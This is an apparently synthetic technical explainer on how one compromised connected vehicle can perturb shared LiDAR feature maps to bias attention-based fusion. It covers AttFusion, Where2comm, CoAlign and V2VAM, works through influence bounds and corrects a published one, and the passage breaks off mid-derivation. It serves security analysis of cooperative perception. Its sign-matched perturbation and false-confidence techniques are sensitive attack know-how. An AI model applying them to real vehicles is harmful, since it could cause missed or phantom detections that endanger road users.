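# How one compromised vehicle can bias attention-based fusion in cooperative perception

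## How vehicles share sensor features and what a compromised one can send

In cooperative perception, also called collaborative perception, connected vehicles exchange sensor information over short-range radio and use it to detect objects together. The ego vehicle is the one that receives the information, combines it with its own and acts on the result. In many recent research systems, the vehicles exchange learned features, which are intermediate arrays of numbers that a neural network computes as it turns raw sensor readings into detections. The ego vehicle combines these features with an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to features that resemble its own. A vehicle that sends altered features can exploit this weighting to make the ego vehicle miss a car, detect one that isn't there, or put one in the wrong place.

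### Why vehicles share, and what they can share

A LiDAR sensor times laser pulses and returns a cloud of points on the surfaces they hit. The pulses do not pass through a parked van, and the points on an object thin out with distance until too few remain to recognise it. *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle trying to turn left at a T-intersection while roadside vehicles block its view of oncoming traffic. Better software cannot recover the hidden cars because the turning vehicle has no measurements of them, but a second vehicle with a clear line of sight can supply those measurements.

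The second vehicle could send its raw point cloud, which is known as early fusion. This preserves everything the sensor measured but takes a lot of radio capacity. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) puts one LiDAR frame at about 4 megabytes and the time available for the whole process at about 100 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues cite a broadcast rate of 27 megabits per second at a range of 300 metres. At that rate, one uncompressed frame would take more than a second to send.

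Late fusion is the opposite extreme, in which each vehicle runs its own detector and sends only the resulting list of objects, usually as boxes with positions and sizes. The messages are tiny, but the list omits any object the sender detected with low confidence. If two vehicles each have too few points on the same distant car to detect it reliably, the ego vehicle receives no report of it.

In intermediate fusion, vehicles share learned features. These contain more information than a list of bounding boxes and compress well. Xu and colleagues compressed theirs by a factor of 4,096, lost about 3% in accuracy, and estimated a transmission time of about 5 milliseconds. Most current research systems use intermediate fusion, and attention-based fusion is one form of it.

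### One LiDAR frame, from points to boxes

Researchers often test attacks on the pipeline that Xu and colleagues built, now usually called AttFusion. The vehicles first broadcast their positions and orientations. Each neighbour uses this information to convert its own point cloud into the coordinate frame of the ego vehicle's LiDAR. The front part of an ordinary object detector then turns the converted points into a feature map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a vector of C learned numbers describing that patch of road.

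These numbers have no individual meanings, because training sets them to whatever values help the later layers find vehicles. An engineer can check that a position or a speed is plausible, but has no such direct check for the seventeenth number in a cell. The maps are also large. Those studied in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) have about 140,000 cells, and moving one car by a small distance requires changing only about 50 of them.

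The sender compresses its map and transmits it, and the ego vehicle decompresses it. Because of the earlier conversion, the vector in each cell of the neighbour's map describes the same patch of road as the one in the same cell of the ego vehicle's map. Fusion depends on this alignment because it works cell by cell. In each cell, the ego vehicle combines one vector from every participant, including itself, into a weighted sum. Each vector's weight depends on how well it matches the ego vehicle's own vector. The last layers of the detector read the fused map and output boxes, each with a confidence value. These layers receive one vector per cell, with no record of how much each vehicle contributed to it.

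### How researchers measure detection, and on what data

Researchers judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the region the two boxes share divided by the region they cover together. Suppose a detector's box for a 4-metre-long car is the right size and shape but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3 metres of length and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.5, but wrong if it is 0.7.

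Average precision (AP) builds on this test. Researchers sort all predictions from most to least confident, then move down the list, recording what share of the predictions so far are correct (precision) and what share of the real objects have been found (recall). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds every object without a false alarm scores 1. Because AP averages over thousands of objects, missing a single car directly ahead of the ego vehicle barely changes it. Studies of targeted attacks therefore also report how often the attack succeeded on its chosen object.

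Most of the experiments use OPV2V, the dataset that Xu and colleagues released with their pipeline. It comes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and contains 11,464 frames from 73 scenes, with 232,913 labelled vehicle boxes. Each frame has between 2 and 7 connected vehicles, although Wang and colleagues describe the range as 2 to 5. The average is 2.89, so a compromised vehicle is typically one of about three participants. The benchmark ignores messages from more than 70 metres away. It counts a car as a detection target if at least one LiDAR point from any connected vehicle hit it, so the targets include cars that the ego vehicle could not have detected alone.

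The results for PointPillar, a widely used detector, show roughly how much sharing helps. Xu and colleagues report AP at a required overlap of 0.7. The second column comes from a simulated copy of Culver City in Los Angeles, with denser and more realistic traffic.

| What the vehicles share | Standard CARLA towns | Simulated Culver City |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.602 | 0.471 |
| Detected objects (late fusion) | 0.781 | 0.668 |
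| Raw points (early fusion) | 0.800 | 0.696 |
| Learned features (intermediate fusion) | 0.815 | 0.735 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from sharing anything at all. In the standard towns, sharing learned features instead of object lists adds 0.034 for PointPillar and up to 0.126 for the other three detectors in the benchmark. A designer who switched from features to object lists for security would lose roughly that much, at least in simulation and without an attacker. In a separate test at one busy intersection, accuracy rose with the number of connected vehicles, but more slowly once there were four.

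Some datasets were recorded on real roads too. V2V4Real covers exchange between vehicles, DAIR-V2X covers exchange between vehicles and roadside equipment, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested their attack on a third, V2X-Real. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, collected eight scenarios with three LiDAR-equipped vehicles on the MCity test track. But Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation remains concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

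### The insider

The usual attacker in this literature is an insider. It controls one vehicle that takes part in the exchange with valid credentials, and it can change that vehicle's software, its sensor data and whatever it transmits. It cannot break the encryption or alter other vehicles' messages, and at least some of the other participants are honest. Zhang and colleagues write the ego vehicle's output at frame i as

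y_i = g( f(V_i), f(A_i) + δ_i, f(X_i^1), …, f(X_i^N) )

Here V_i, A_i and the X_i are the LiDAR frames of the ego vehicle, the compromised vehicle and the honest neighbours. The function f turns a frame into what the vehicles share, in this case a feature map, and g covers everything the ego vehicle does afterwards, from fusion to the final boxes. The compromised vehicle adds a perturbation δ_i to its own features, chosen to cause a particular error in y_i.

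To choose δ_i well, the attacker needs to know g. Most studies assume it has the full model, including every trained parameter. This is plausible because the compromised vehicle has to run a copy of the feature network to take part. Wang and colleagues add that manufacturers might share models so that their vehicles can work together, and that an attacker could also extract a model from hardware or software updates. Where vehicles run different networks, the attacker has to optimise against its own network and hope that the result carries over to the others.

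Timing restricts the attacker more. Vehicles produce a new frame every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the altered features must arrive before the ego vehicle fuses that frame. The attacker cannot wait for V_i, so it works from the ego vehicle's previous feature map and corrects for the motion in between, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. The first published attack of this kind, by James Tu and colleagues in 2021, assumed access to everyone's data from the same frame, an assumption Zhang and colleagues reject as impractical.

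They still give the attacker the previous frames of all the vehicles. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption too, because the attacker may be out of radio contact with some of the ego vehicle's partners. With a range of 70 metres, two vehicles on opposite sides of the ego vehicle, each 60 metres from it, can both reach it but not each other. The attacker then does not know which other vectors will enter the weighted sum, or how many, and a perturbation tuned for two participants may fail when a third dilutes it.

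The last restriction is the budget ε, a limit on the size of the perturbation. Usually, no single number in the feature map may change by more than ε. The radio link does not enforce this limit, so a compromised vehicle can send any value that the message format allows. The budget represents checks that the ego vehicle might run, such as rejecting values outside the range that an uncompromised network produces. How much the budget constrains an attack therefore depends on those checks, which are mostly hypothetical in the studies. Zhang and colleagues require the attacker's features to stay within their valid range. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the perturbations in that earlier work as unbounded and say that a simple range check would defeat the attack. Comparisons between attacks mean little unless the attacks use the same ε.

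### Why signatures do not stop it

Vehicle messages carry digital signatures under standards such as IEEE 1609.2. A valid signature shows that the sender held an accepted certificate and that nobody changed the message after signing. This keeps out senders without a certificate and prevents tampering in transit. However, a compromised vehicle alters the data before signing it. Its software computes the feature map, adds δ, and passes the sum to the signing module, so the false features carry a valid signature. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore treat their attack as independent of whatever authentication the channel uses.

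Under ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the European specification for messages about perceived objects, a certificate states which types of message its holder may send. The receiver discards any message that does not match those permissions. For messages about perceived objects, the field for detailed permissions so far contains only a version number. These checks do not test whether a message describes the road accurately. According to ETSI, enough independent honest sources may allow a receiver to identify manipulated data.

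The same specification has vehicles change their identifiers when their certificates change, and report all objects as new afterwards, so that observers cannot link successive messages. This protects drivers' privacy but probably makes it harder for an ego vehicle to build a long record of which senders have been reliable.

Another option is to run the perception software inside protected hardware that even the vehicle's owner cannot modify. Zhang and colleagues consider this possible in principle, but hard to deploy and vulnerable to attacks that extract secrets from the hardware's physical behaviour.

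### What vehicles exchange on the road in 2026

The standardised messages for sharing perception carry lists of objects. ETSI's message has containers for perceived objects, the sender's sensors and the regions of road those sensors cover, but none for a feature map. ETSI followed its specification with *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), for checking that different makers' equipment works together. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) also defines its message in terms of detected objects, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses that format in research on protecting pedestrians and cyclists at intersections with traffic lights.

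Connected vehicles already on the road mostly do something simpler, such as sending hazard warnings. *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025), a presentation by the European road operators' platform C-Roads, counts 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units. Volkswagen has built around 2.3 million such vehicles, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*, and offers a hazard alert function on many of its models. The industry's CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium sets exact conditions under which a vehicle may send a hazard warning. Its work on cooperative driver assistance is at an early stage.

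American deployment is smaller. The basic safety message reports a vehicle's own position and motion, and NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, says crash avoidance needs ten messages per second. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes readiness demonstrations at federally funded sites in Texas and Utah in July and August 2026. They showed traffic-light priority for emergency vehicles, red-light warnings, and protection for pedestrians and cyclists. The department was still inviting proposals, due in late September, for small prototypes of cooperative automated driving.

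These deployed services use no attention weights, so an attack on attention-based fusion would not work against them. A compromised vehicle can still send a false object list, which Zhang and colleagues call trivial because it only has to add or move a box. But the receiver can trace each object to its sender and check the report against its own sensors and other reports. Before vehicles could share features, manufacturers would have to agree on a common network or on adapters between their networks, because a network cannot interpret the C numbers from another that was trained separately. That agreement would also make it easier for an insider to obtain the model needed for an attack.

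## How attention weights each vehicle's features

AttFusion computes the weights in each cell by arithmetic on the vectors themselves, and the fusion step has no trained parameters of its own. Wang and colleagues write this kind of fusion, for one cell, as

F = softmax( X Xᵀ / √C ) X

Here X is a table with C columns and one row for each of the N vehicles, so each row is one vehicle's vector for that patch of road.

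In attention, the receiver usually compares its query vector with a key vector from each participant, then adds up the participants' value vectors, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Most networks compute the query, key and value by multiplying the input by three trained matrices. The formula above omits these matrices and uses X unchanged in all three places, so one vector serves as query, key and value. The vector a vehicle sends therefore determines both how much weight it gets and what it contributes.

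### One cell, step by step

For the ego vehicle v, the formula comes down to three lines:

s_j = (x_v · x_j) / √C

α_j = exp(s_j) / ( exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N) )

x_fused = α_1 x_1 + … + α_N x_N

The first line computes vehicle j's score. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. These sums vary more when the vectors are longer, and dividing by √C compensates for this. In the models that accompany *SimBEV2X* (2026), a simulated dataset for cooperative perception, a cell holds 80 or 256 numbers, so the divisor is about 9 or 16. Without the division, the scores would often differ so much that one vehicle would get nearly all the weight.

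The softmax on the second line turns the scores into attention weights, and the third line is the weighted sum. The ego vehicle also has a score for how well its vector matches itself. The full formula computes a row of weights for every vehicle as receiver, but the ego vehicle needs only its own row.

Take C = 4 and three vehicles, all honest:

| Vehicle | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
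|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (4 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.576 |
| Honest neighbour | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.212 |
| Third vehicle | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.212 |

The fused vector is about (1.576, 1, 0.212, 1). The ego vehicle gets more than half of the total weight, although its score is only one point higher than the others'. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, and each point of difference multiplies that ratio by e, about 2.72.

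The neighbour and the third vehicle get the same score because their vectors differ only in the third number, where the ego vehicle has a zero, so that number doesn't affect the score. The neighbour's third number, a 1, still enters the fused vector, multiplied by 0.212.

### What the weights respond to

Because the weights sum to one, a vehicle can gain weight only if others lose it. The fused vector is a weighted average, so each of its numbers lies between the smallest and largest values the vehicles supplied for that position. This limits what one vehicle can do, but it also weakens genuine evidence that only one vehicle has.

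The score depends on length as well as direction. The vector (2, 2, 0, 2) points the same way as the third vehicle's (1, 1, 0, 1) but scores 4 instead of 2, which is more than the ego vehicle's score for itself. That score is the squared length of the ego vector divided by √C, here 6/2 = 3. Another vehicle scores higher only if its vector's component along the ego vector is longer than the ego vector itself. This could happen with an honest vehicle, for instance if it is closer to an object and its network responds more strongly.

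If the ego vector is zero, every score is zero and every vehicle gets a weight of 1/N. A real network's vectors may not be exactly zero, but short vectors have almost the same effect. With three vehicles and all scores between 0 and 0.1, every weight lies between 0.31 and 0.36. The ego vehicle most needs help in cells it cannot see, but its own vector is likely to contain the least information there. The weights in those cells may therefore be nearly equal, giving little preference to the vehicle with the clear view.

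Even when all the vehicles are honest, a wrong ego vector is worse than a short one. Suppose the network has learned to represent empty road as (0, 1, 2, 0) and a car as (3, 1, 0, 1). The ego vehicle and one neighbour both have their view blocked and produce the empty-road vector, while a second neighbour sees a car. The scores are 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, so the only vehicle that sees the car supplies 6% of the fused vector.

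AttFusion still improves detection on OPV2V, so training must produce features for which this rarely does much damage. Training can adjust the feature network before the fusion step and the detection layers after it, and the detection layers can learn to respond to weak signs of a car. But the rule gives more weight to vectors that resemble the ego vehicle's, and resemblance is not evidence that a vector describes the road correctly. The rule also compares raw vectors without checking whether the other vehicles agree with one another, which Wang and colleagues identify as the weakness that attacks exploit.

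### Trained matrices and wider comparisons

Weighting each cell separately improved on earlier designs, several of which *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) compares. When2com gave each vehicle one weight for its whole map, so the weight could not reflect that a vehicle had a good view of one street and none of the next. V2VNet averaged the vehicles' features. DiscoNet used a small trained network to produce a weight for each location.

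Later designs mostly add the trained matrices that AttFusion lacks. The score becomes

s_j = (W_Q x_v) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where d is the length of the multiplied vectors, and the weighted sum runs over W_V x_j instead of x_j. This lets a network learn that an empty cell in the ego vehicle's map should match a car in someone else's. In the example with the hidden car, suppose W_Q moves the third number of the ego vector into first place and sets the rest to zero. The query is then (2, 0, 0, 0). If the keys stay as they were, the scores are 0 for both vehicles with a blocked view and 3 for the one that sees the car, whose weight rises from 0.063 to 0.909.

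The weights still sum to one, but the ego vehicle's score for itself is no longer the squared length of its feature vector and can be negative. A zero ego vector still produces equal weights, unless the network adds trained constants to the query and keys. Many designs use several sets of matrices, called heads, in parallel. Each head computes its own weights, so a vehicle has one attention weight per head in each cell.

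V2X-ViT and CoBEVT also widen the comparison beyond a single cell. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) alternates between layers that compare participants and layers that compare locations within windows of several sizes. It is designed for exchanges that include roadside equipment as well as vehicles. Its attention between participants uses an additional weight matrix for each combination of sender and receiver type, so a message from one vehicle to another can count differently from the same message sent by a roadside unit. The *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) describes this as an enhancement of ordinary self-attention. After the first round of layers, the ego vehicle's vectors contain information from other participants, and later queries build on that mixture.

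CoBEVT, originally designed for cameras, first applies attention within local windows and then among sparsely spaced cells across the whole map. The version in *SimBEV2X* uses four heads and windows of 8 by 8 cells. If a window includes the same 64 cells from each of three vehicles, the softmax divides the weight among 192 vectors instead of three. One vehicle's total share is then the sum of 64 weights, and a vector it sends for one cell can affect the fused result in other cells.

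### Confidence maps in Where2comm

Where2comm reduces the radio load by having each vehicle send only selected cells of its feature map. Each vehicle runs the detector's output layers on its own feature map to obtain a confidence map C_j, with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell. High values mark cells where it probably sees an object. The vehicle sends the feature vectors for as many of the highest-confidence cells as the radio capacity allows, along with a request map, 1 − C_j, that marks where it lacks information. In any later rounds of messages, a sender ranks cells by its own confidence multiplied by the receiver's request.

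The ego vehicle then computes multi-head attention weights in each cell and multiplies each by the sender's confidence there:

W_j = (attention weight of j) × C_j

In the worked example, the confidences could be 0.2 for the ego vehicle, 0.9 for the neighbour and 0.3 for the third vehicle. Multiplying by them changes the weights from 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 to 0.115, 0.191 and 0.064. The neighbour now contributes more than the ego vehicle, although its vector is no more similar than before. The new weights add up to 0.370, and the published equations do not rescale them to add up to one. A small trained network processes the weighted sum of the features before detection and can compensate for some of the difference in scale.

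The confidence map partly corrects AttFusion's bias toward resemblance, since a vehicle with a clear view can outweigh one whose features match better. But the ego vehicle computes C_j by subtracting the sender's request map from one, so a compromised sender can influence this factor as well as the vector. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, add that features that appear informative are also more likely to pass the selection step and reach the ego vehicle.

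The benefit to honest vehicles varied between datasets. In camera-only tests on OPV2V, Hu and colleagues measured an average precision (AP) of 0.350 with ordinary attention, at a required overlap of 0.5. AP rose to 0.388 with several heads, to 0.398 when the features also encoded distance from the sensor, and to 0.473 with confidence maps. On V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset, the confidence maps did not raise AP at that overlap, and on images from simulated drones they raised it by 0.005.

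### Several scales in CoAlign

Cell-by-cell fusion depends on the maps being aligned, and position errors break that alignment. In *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) added random errors to the vehicles' positions (standard deviation 0.6 metres) and headings (0.6 degrees) on OPV2V. The AP of three earlier fusion methods, measured at a required overlap of 0.5, fell by 0.230 for F-Cooper, 0.094 for V2VNet and 0.054 for DiscoNet.

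The CoAlign system corrects vehicle positions before fusion. Each vehicle sends its feature map along with the boxes it detected and an uncertainty for each box. The ego vehicle groups boxes that seem to show the same object. It then holds its own position fixed and adjusts the others so that the boxes in each group match as closely as possible, giving uncertain boxes less influence. This reduced the median relative position error by 75%. The boxes and their uncertainties arrive in the same messages as the features, so every sender can influence the position correction as well as the fusion.

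CoAlign handles the remaining errors by fusing the maps at several resolutions. If a cell is 0.4 metres wide, an error of 0.4 metres moves a car's features by one cell. At a resolution four times coarser, the same error moves them by a quarter of a cell, so the vectors still mostly overlap. The fine scale preserves detail that the coarse scale loses. *FeaKM* (2025) describes a similar scheme, which reduces the maps to each scale, fuses them there, enlarges the coarser results and joins everything into one map.

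Wang and colleagues classify CoAlign as attention-based. When such a system uses attention at each resolution, it computes separate weights for each, so a vehicle can have a large share of the weight at one resolution and a small share at another. The detection layers receive the results from both.

### Rows, columns and a maximum in V2VAM

V2VAM is designed for radio links that lose part of the data. In *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) first pass each received map through a network trained to restore damaged features. For each cell, this network generates a filter that recomputes the vector from the surrounding 5 by 5 cells. The network is trained to reproduce the map as it was before transmission, so it learns to undo accidental losses, but its training includes no examples of deliberate changes.

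Attention then works within the ego vehicle's map and between vehicles. V2VAM computes query, key and value with trained matrices and uses criss-cross attention, which compares each cell with the cells in its row and column. On a grid of 200 by 504 cells, that takes 703 comparisons per cell, instead of 100,800 for the whole grid. A second pass connects any two cells, because each cell's row crosses every other cell's column. Information from one received cell can therefore spread much further than in AttFusion, where it stays in the same cell during fusion.

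V2VAM also takes a maximum across vehicles. For the three vectors in the worked example, the number-by-number maximum is (2, 1, 1, 1), whereas AttFusion's weighted average is (1.576, 1, 0.212, 1). The maximum keeps the neighbour's third number at full strength although no other vehicle supports it. This helps when only the neighbour sees a car, but it also means that more honest vehicles do not dilute a large value from one sender. V2VAM applies the maximum after attention, so the sent vector does not pass through unchanged, but AttFusion's averaging limit no longer applies.

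### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues still uses V2X-ViT and CoBEVT as its representative examples of feature fusion. The newer systems it lists mostly add components for conditions where the older ones performed poorly. CoBEVMoE selects among specialised sub-networks, Hyper-V2X estimates how uncertain the fused map is, and AFFormer handles noise and interference on the radio channel.

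*SRA-CP* (2025) stays closest to AttFusion. The ego vehicle's vector in a cell supplies the query, and only vehicles that chose to send that cell supply keys and values, so the others receive no weight. The system combines the result with the ego vehicle's features in a residual update, and uses the ego vehicle's features alone when no messages arrive. If just one vehicle sent the cell, the softmax covers a single score and gives that vehicle a weight of 1, however poorly its key matches the query. The residual update then limits that vehicle's influence. CoBEVFusion, one of the benchmark models in *SimBEV2X*, applies CoBEVT's attention, then takes a number-by-number maximum.

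Other recent systems replace the grid with one vector per object, so a message contains far fewer vectors than a feature map. In *SparseCoop* (2025), the ego vehicle first merges the objects it can match with a partner's, then applies attention between its own objects and all those it received. *UniMM-V2X* (2025) converts other participants' object vectors into the ego vehicle's coordinates and applies multi-head attention to the combined set, but it fuses maps of occupied space by taking the maximum.

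Attention remains common in new designs, but few use AttFusion's plain dot product. Security researchers have been slower to switch to newer designs. Wang and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments on AttFusion, Where2comm, CoAlign and V2VAM, all from 2021 or 2022, and He and colleagues still used Where2comm in 2026.

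## How much influence one altered feature vector can gain

AttFusion's fusion step is plain arithmetic, so a few lines of algebra are enough to work out how far one altered vector can move the result in a cell. The formulas hold for any vectors, but the effect of a given budget depends on how large the vectors in a trained network are, which has to be measured.

### The score gain

Let x_a be the vector that the compromised vehicle would honestly send for a cell. It sends x_a + δ instead, and its score becomes

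x_v · (x_a + δ) / √C = s_a + (x_v · δ) / √C

The last term is the score gain Δ. It depends on the ego vector and the perturbation but not on x_a, so the attacker's score rises by the same amount whatever its own sensors detected.

Suppose no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. Each entry then adds at most ε times the absolute value of the matching entry of x_v, and it does so when the two have the same sign. Adding up the entries gives

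Δ ≤ ε ‖x_v‖₁ / √C

where ‖x_v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the ego vector. The perturbation δ = ε · sign(x_v), which is +ε where the ego vector is positive and −ε where it is negative, reaches this limit exactly.

Suppose the third vehicle in the worked example is compromised and ε = 0.5. The absolute values in the ego vector (2, 1, 0, 1) add up to 4 and √C is 2, so Δ = 1. The vehicle sends (1.5, 1.5, 0, 1.5) instead of (1, 1, 0, 1), which raises its score from 2 to 3. The third entry of the ego vector is zero, so the attacker can set the third entry of its own vector to any value without changing the score.

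A change of 0.5 is large relative to entries of 1, but the example has only four entries. Wang and colleagues, who derive the same limit, say the gain falls with √C. That is true if ‖x_v‖₁ stays fixed, but it is normally larger for a vector with more entries. If the entries have an average absolute value μ, then ‖x_v‖₁ = Cμ and the limit becomes εμ√C, which grows with C. For C = 384, the value they use to illustrate their formula, and μ = 1, a budget of ε = 0.1 allows a gain of almost 2 points. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out. If all the entries have absolute value μ, the typical gain from such changes is only εμ, about a twentieth as much.

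The attacker has to estimate the signs of the entries of x_v from the previous frame. A wrong sign subtracts an entry's contribution instead of adding it. In the worked example, a mistake on the last entry would halve the gain. Mistakes are probably most common on entries near zero, where they reduce the gain least.

Wang and colleagues build δ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that improves the attacker's objective and then trims δ to the budget. They state that this reaches the maximum gain. If the attention weight were the only objective, a single step would be enough, because the gradient always points along x_v. But their objective also rewards making objects disappear, so the final δ may produce less than the maximum gain.

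The derivation also assumes that the attacker can choose δ freely. If vehicles compress their feature maps, the attacker controls only the compressed message, so the altered feature vector must be one that the ego vehicle's decompression network can output.

### From score to weight

The effect on the weight is easiest to see through the odds, meaning the vehicle's weight divided by the weight of all the others together. Write α for the compromised vehicle's weight before the attack and α' for its weight afterwards. By the softmax formula,

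α / (1 − α) = exp(s_a) / (sum of exp(s_j) over the other vehicles)

The attack raises s_a by Δ and leaves the other scores alone, so it multiplies the odds by e^Δ. Solving for the weight gives

α' = αe^Δ / (1 − α + αe^Δ)

In the worked example, adding one point to the compromised vehicle's score raises its odds from 0.269 to 0.731 and about doubles its weight, from 0.212 to 0.422. The ego vehicle's weight falls from 0.576 to 0.422, equal to the compromised vehicle's, and the honest neighbour's falls from 0.212 to 0.155.

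The odds grow exponentially with Δ, but the weight can't exceed 1. A tiny weight is multiplied by nearly e^Δ, while a weight already near 1 can rise only slightly. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that if one score changes by Δ, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to at most Δ/2. The compromised vehicle's gain is half of that total, because it equals the other vehicles' combined loss, so its weight can rise by at most Δ/4 from any starting value. For Δ = 1, the largest possible rise is 0.245, from 0.378 to 0.622, compared with a limit of 0.25. The limit is almost exact when Δ is small.

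The odds rule also covers several of the other designs. With the trained matrices W_Q and W_K, the same argument gives

Δ ≤ ε ‖W_Kᵀ W_Q x_v‖₁ / √d

The attacker now matches the signs of δ to those of W_Kᵀ W_Q x_v instead of x_v. With several heads, the signs that maximize the score differ from head to head, so one δ generally cannot reach the maximum in all of them. Where attention compares whole windows of cells, as in CoBEVT, the compromised vehicle can raise the scores of all its vectors in the window. If each score rises by Δ, the vehicle's total share follows the same formula.

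In Where2comm, the third vehicle's confidence of 0.3 reduced its honest contribution to 0.064. If it adds the perturbation and reports a confidence of 1, its contribution rises to 0.422, compared with 0.084 from the ego vehicle and 0.140 from the neighbour. More than half of that increase comes from the false confidence, which has no effect on the score.

### The published bound and its repair

Wang and colleagues publish a limit on the weight that needs no knowledge of α:

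α' ≤ e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

This formula can't be right in general. Without an attack, Δ is 0 and the formula limits every vehicle's weight to 1/N. Because the weights sum to one, they would all have to be equal, and attention would only average the vehicles' features.

The error is in one step of the proof. Wang and colleagues assume that every honest score is at most β. They replace the compromised vehicle's score with β + Δ, which is sound because it can only raise that vehicle's weight. They then replace the sum over the other vehicles, which appears in the denominator, with its largest possible value, (N − 1)e^β. Enlarging the denominator makes the fraction smaller, so the result may no longer be an upper bound. In the appendix, they say that this step assumes roughly equal scores and call the result approximate. In the main text, they present it as an upper bound and assume only that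 the scores are bounded.

The odds rule implies that the weight α' increases with α and equals the published expression when α = 1/N. The formula therefore holds if the compromised vehicle's honest weight was at most 1/N and fails if it was higher. It holds in the worked example because the honest weight was 0.212, which is below one third.

The formula clearly fails when the ego vector is still (2, 1, 0, 1), the neighbour sends all zeros, and the compromised vehicle's honest vector is (3, 2, 0, 1). The scores are then 3, 0 and 4.5, so the compromised vehicle has a weight of 0.810 before it changes anything. Raising its score by one point increases this weight to 0.921, above the formula's maximum of 0.576.

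The formula also fails in the earlier, more ordinary example of the hidden car. The ego vehicle and one neighbour had their view blocked and produced the empty-road vector (0, 1, 2, 0), while a second neighbour saw the car and produced (3, 1, 0, 1). If the neighbour with the blocked view is compromised and ε = 0.5, the gain is 0.75 and that neighbour's weight rises from its honest value of 0.468 to 0.651, above the formula's limit of 0.514.

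A valid bound has to account for how much the honest scores differ. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest honest scores in the cell, including the score that the compromised vehicle would have had. No other vehicle's score is then more than R below s_a, so the sum over the others is at least (N − 1) · exp(s_a − R). Putting this smallest value into the denominator gives

α' ≤ e^(Δ+R) / (e^(Δ+R) + N − 1)

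When all honest scores are equal, R is zero and this becomes the published formula. The table compares the two, with N = 3 in every row.

| Case | Honest weight | Δ | Weight under attack | Published formula | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.212 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.576 | 0.787 |
| Hidden car | 0.468 | 0.75 | 0.651 | 0.514 | 0.887 |
| Neighbour sends zeros | 0.810 | 1 | 0.921 | 0.576 | 0.992 |

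The repaired bound is correct but loose, and it becomes useless if the scores can vary much. If we know only that they lie between −5 and 5, R could be 10, and the bound then allows one vehicle among 50 to hold more than 99% of the weight without any attack. The softmax does give nearly all the weight to a vehicle whose score is 10 points above the others. The exact formula is a better choice when the honest weight is known.

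The mistake does not undermine the attack by Wang and colleagues, which optimises the attention weight directly and does not use the bound. But anyone who used the bound as a safety limit would underestimate the risk in cells where the compromised vehicle's unaltered features already match the ego vehicle's unusually well or are unusually strong. This can happen near an object that the compromised vehicle sees clearly.

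### Why more vehicles help only a little

One might expect a crowd of honest vehicles to drown out a single compromised one. Suppose all N vehicles would honestly have equal scores, so that each has a weight of 1/N. To hold a share p of the weight, the compromised vehicle needs

Δ = ln( (N − 1) p / (1 − p) )

| Vehicles in the cell | Gain needed for half the weight | Gain needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
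| 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

Doubling the number of other vehicles adds only ln 2, or about 0.7 points, to the gain the attacker needs. Because the gain is proportional to ε, the attacker needs a budget only 1.7 times as large to keep 90% of the attention weight with 49 other vehicles as with four. Under a plain average, the same increase, from 5 vehicles to 50 in total, would cut the effect of a given δ to a tenth, so the attacker would need a perturbation ten times as large for the same effect.

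When scores are equal, the attacker's odds are inversely proportional to the number of other vehicles. The attacker can cancel this reduction with a gain that grows only as the logarithm of that number. Wang and colleagues write that the attacker's influence decreases linearly with the number of other vehicles, which is less exact.

The table probably overstates how much additional vehicles dilute the compromised vehicle's influence, because its figures are based on every additional vehicle scoring as high as the rest. A vehicle that scores three points below the others adds only e^−3, or about 5%, as much to the denominator as each of them does. Vehicles that are far away or have a blocked view may well score this low.

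### From weight to fused vector

The harm depends on how far the compromised vehicle moves the fused vector, not on its weight alone. If it sent the same vector as every other vehicle, the weights would make no difference.

Let m be the weighted average of the vectors from all the other vehicles, including the ego vehicle. The attack shrinks all their weights by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same and m does not change. The fused vector is therefore

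x_fused = m + α' (x_a + δ − m)

It lies on the line from m to the vector that the compromised vehicle sent, a fraction α' of the way along. Before the attack it was m + α(x_a − m). Subtracting one from the other gives the shift:

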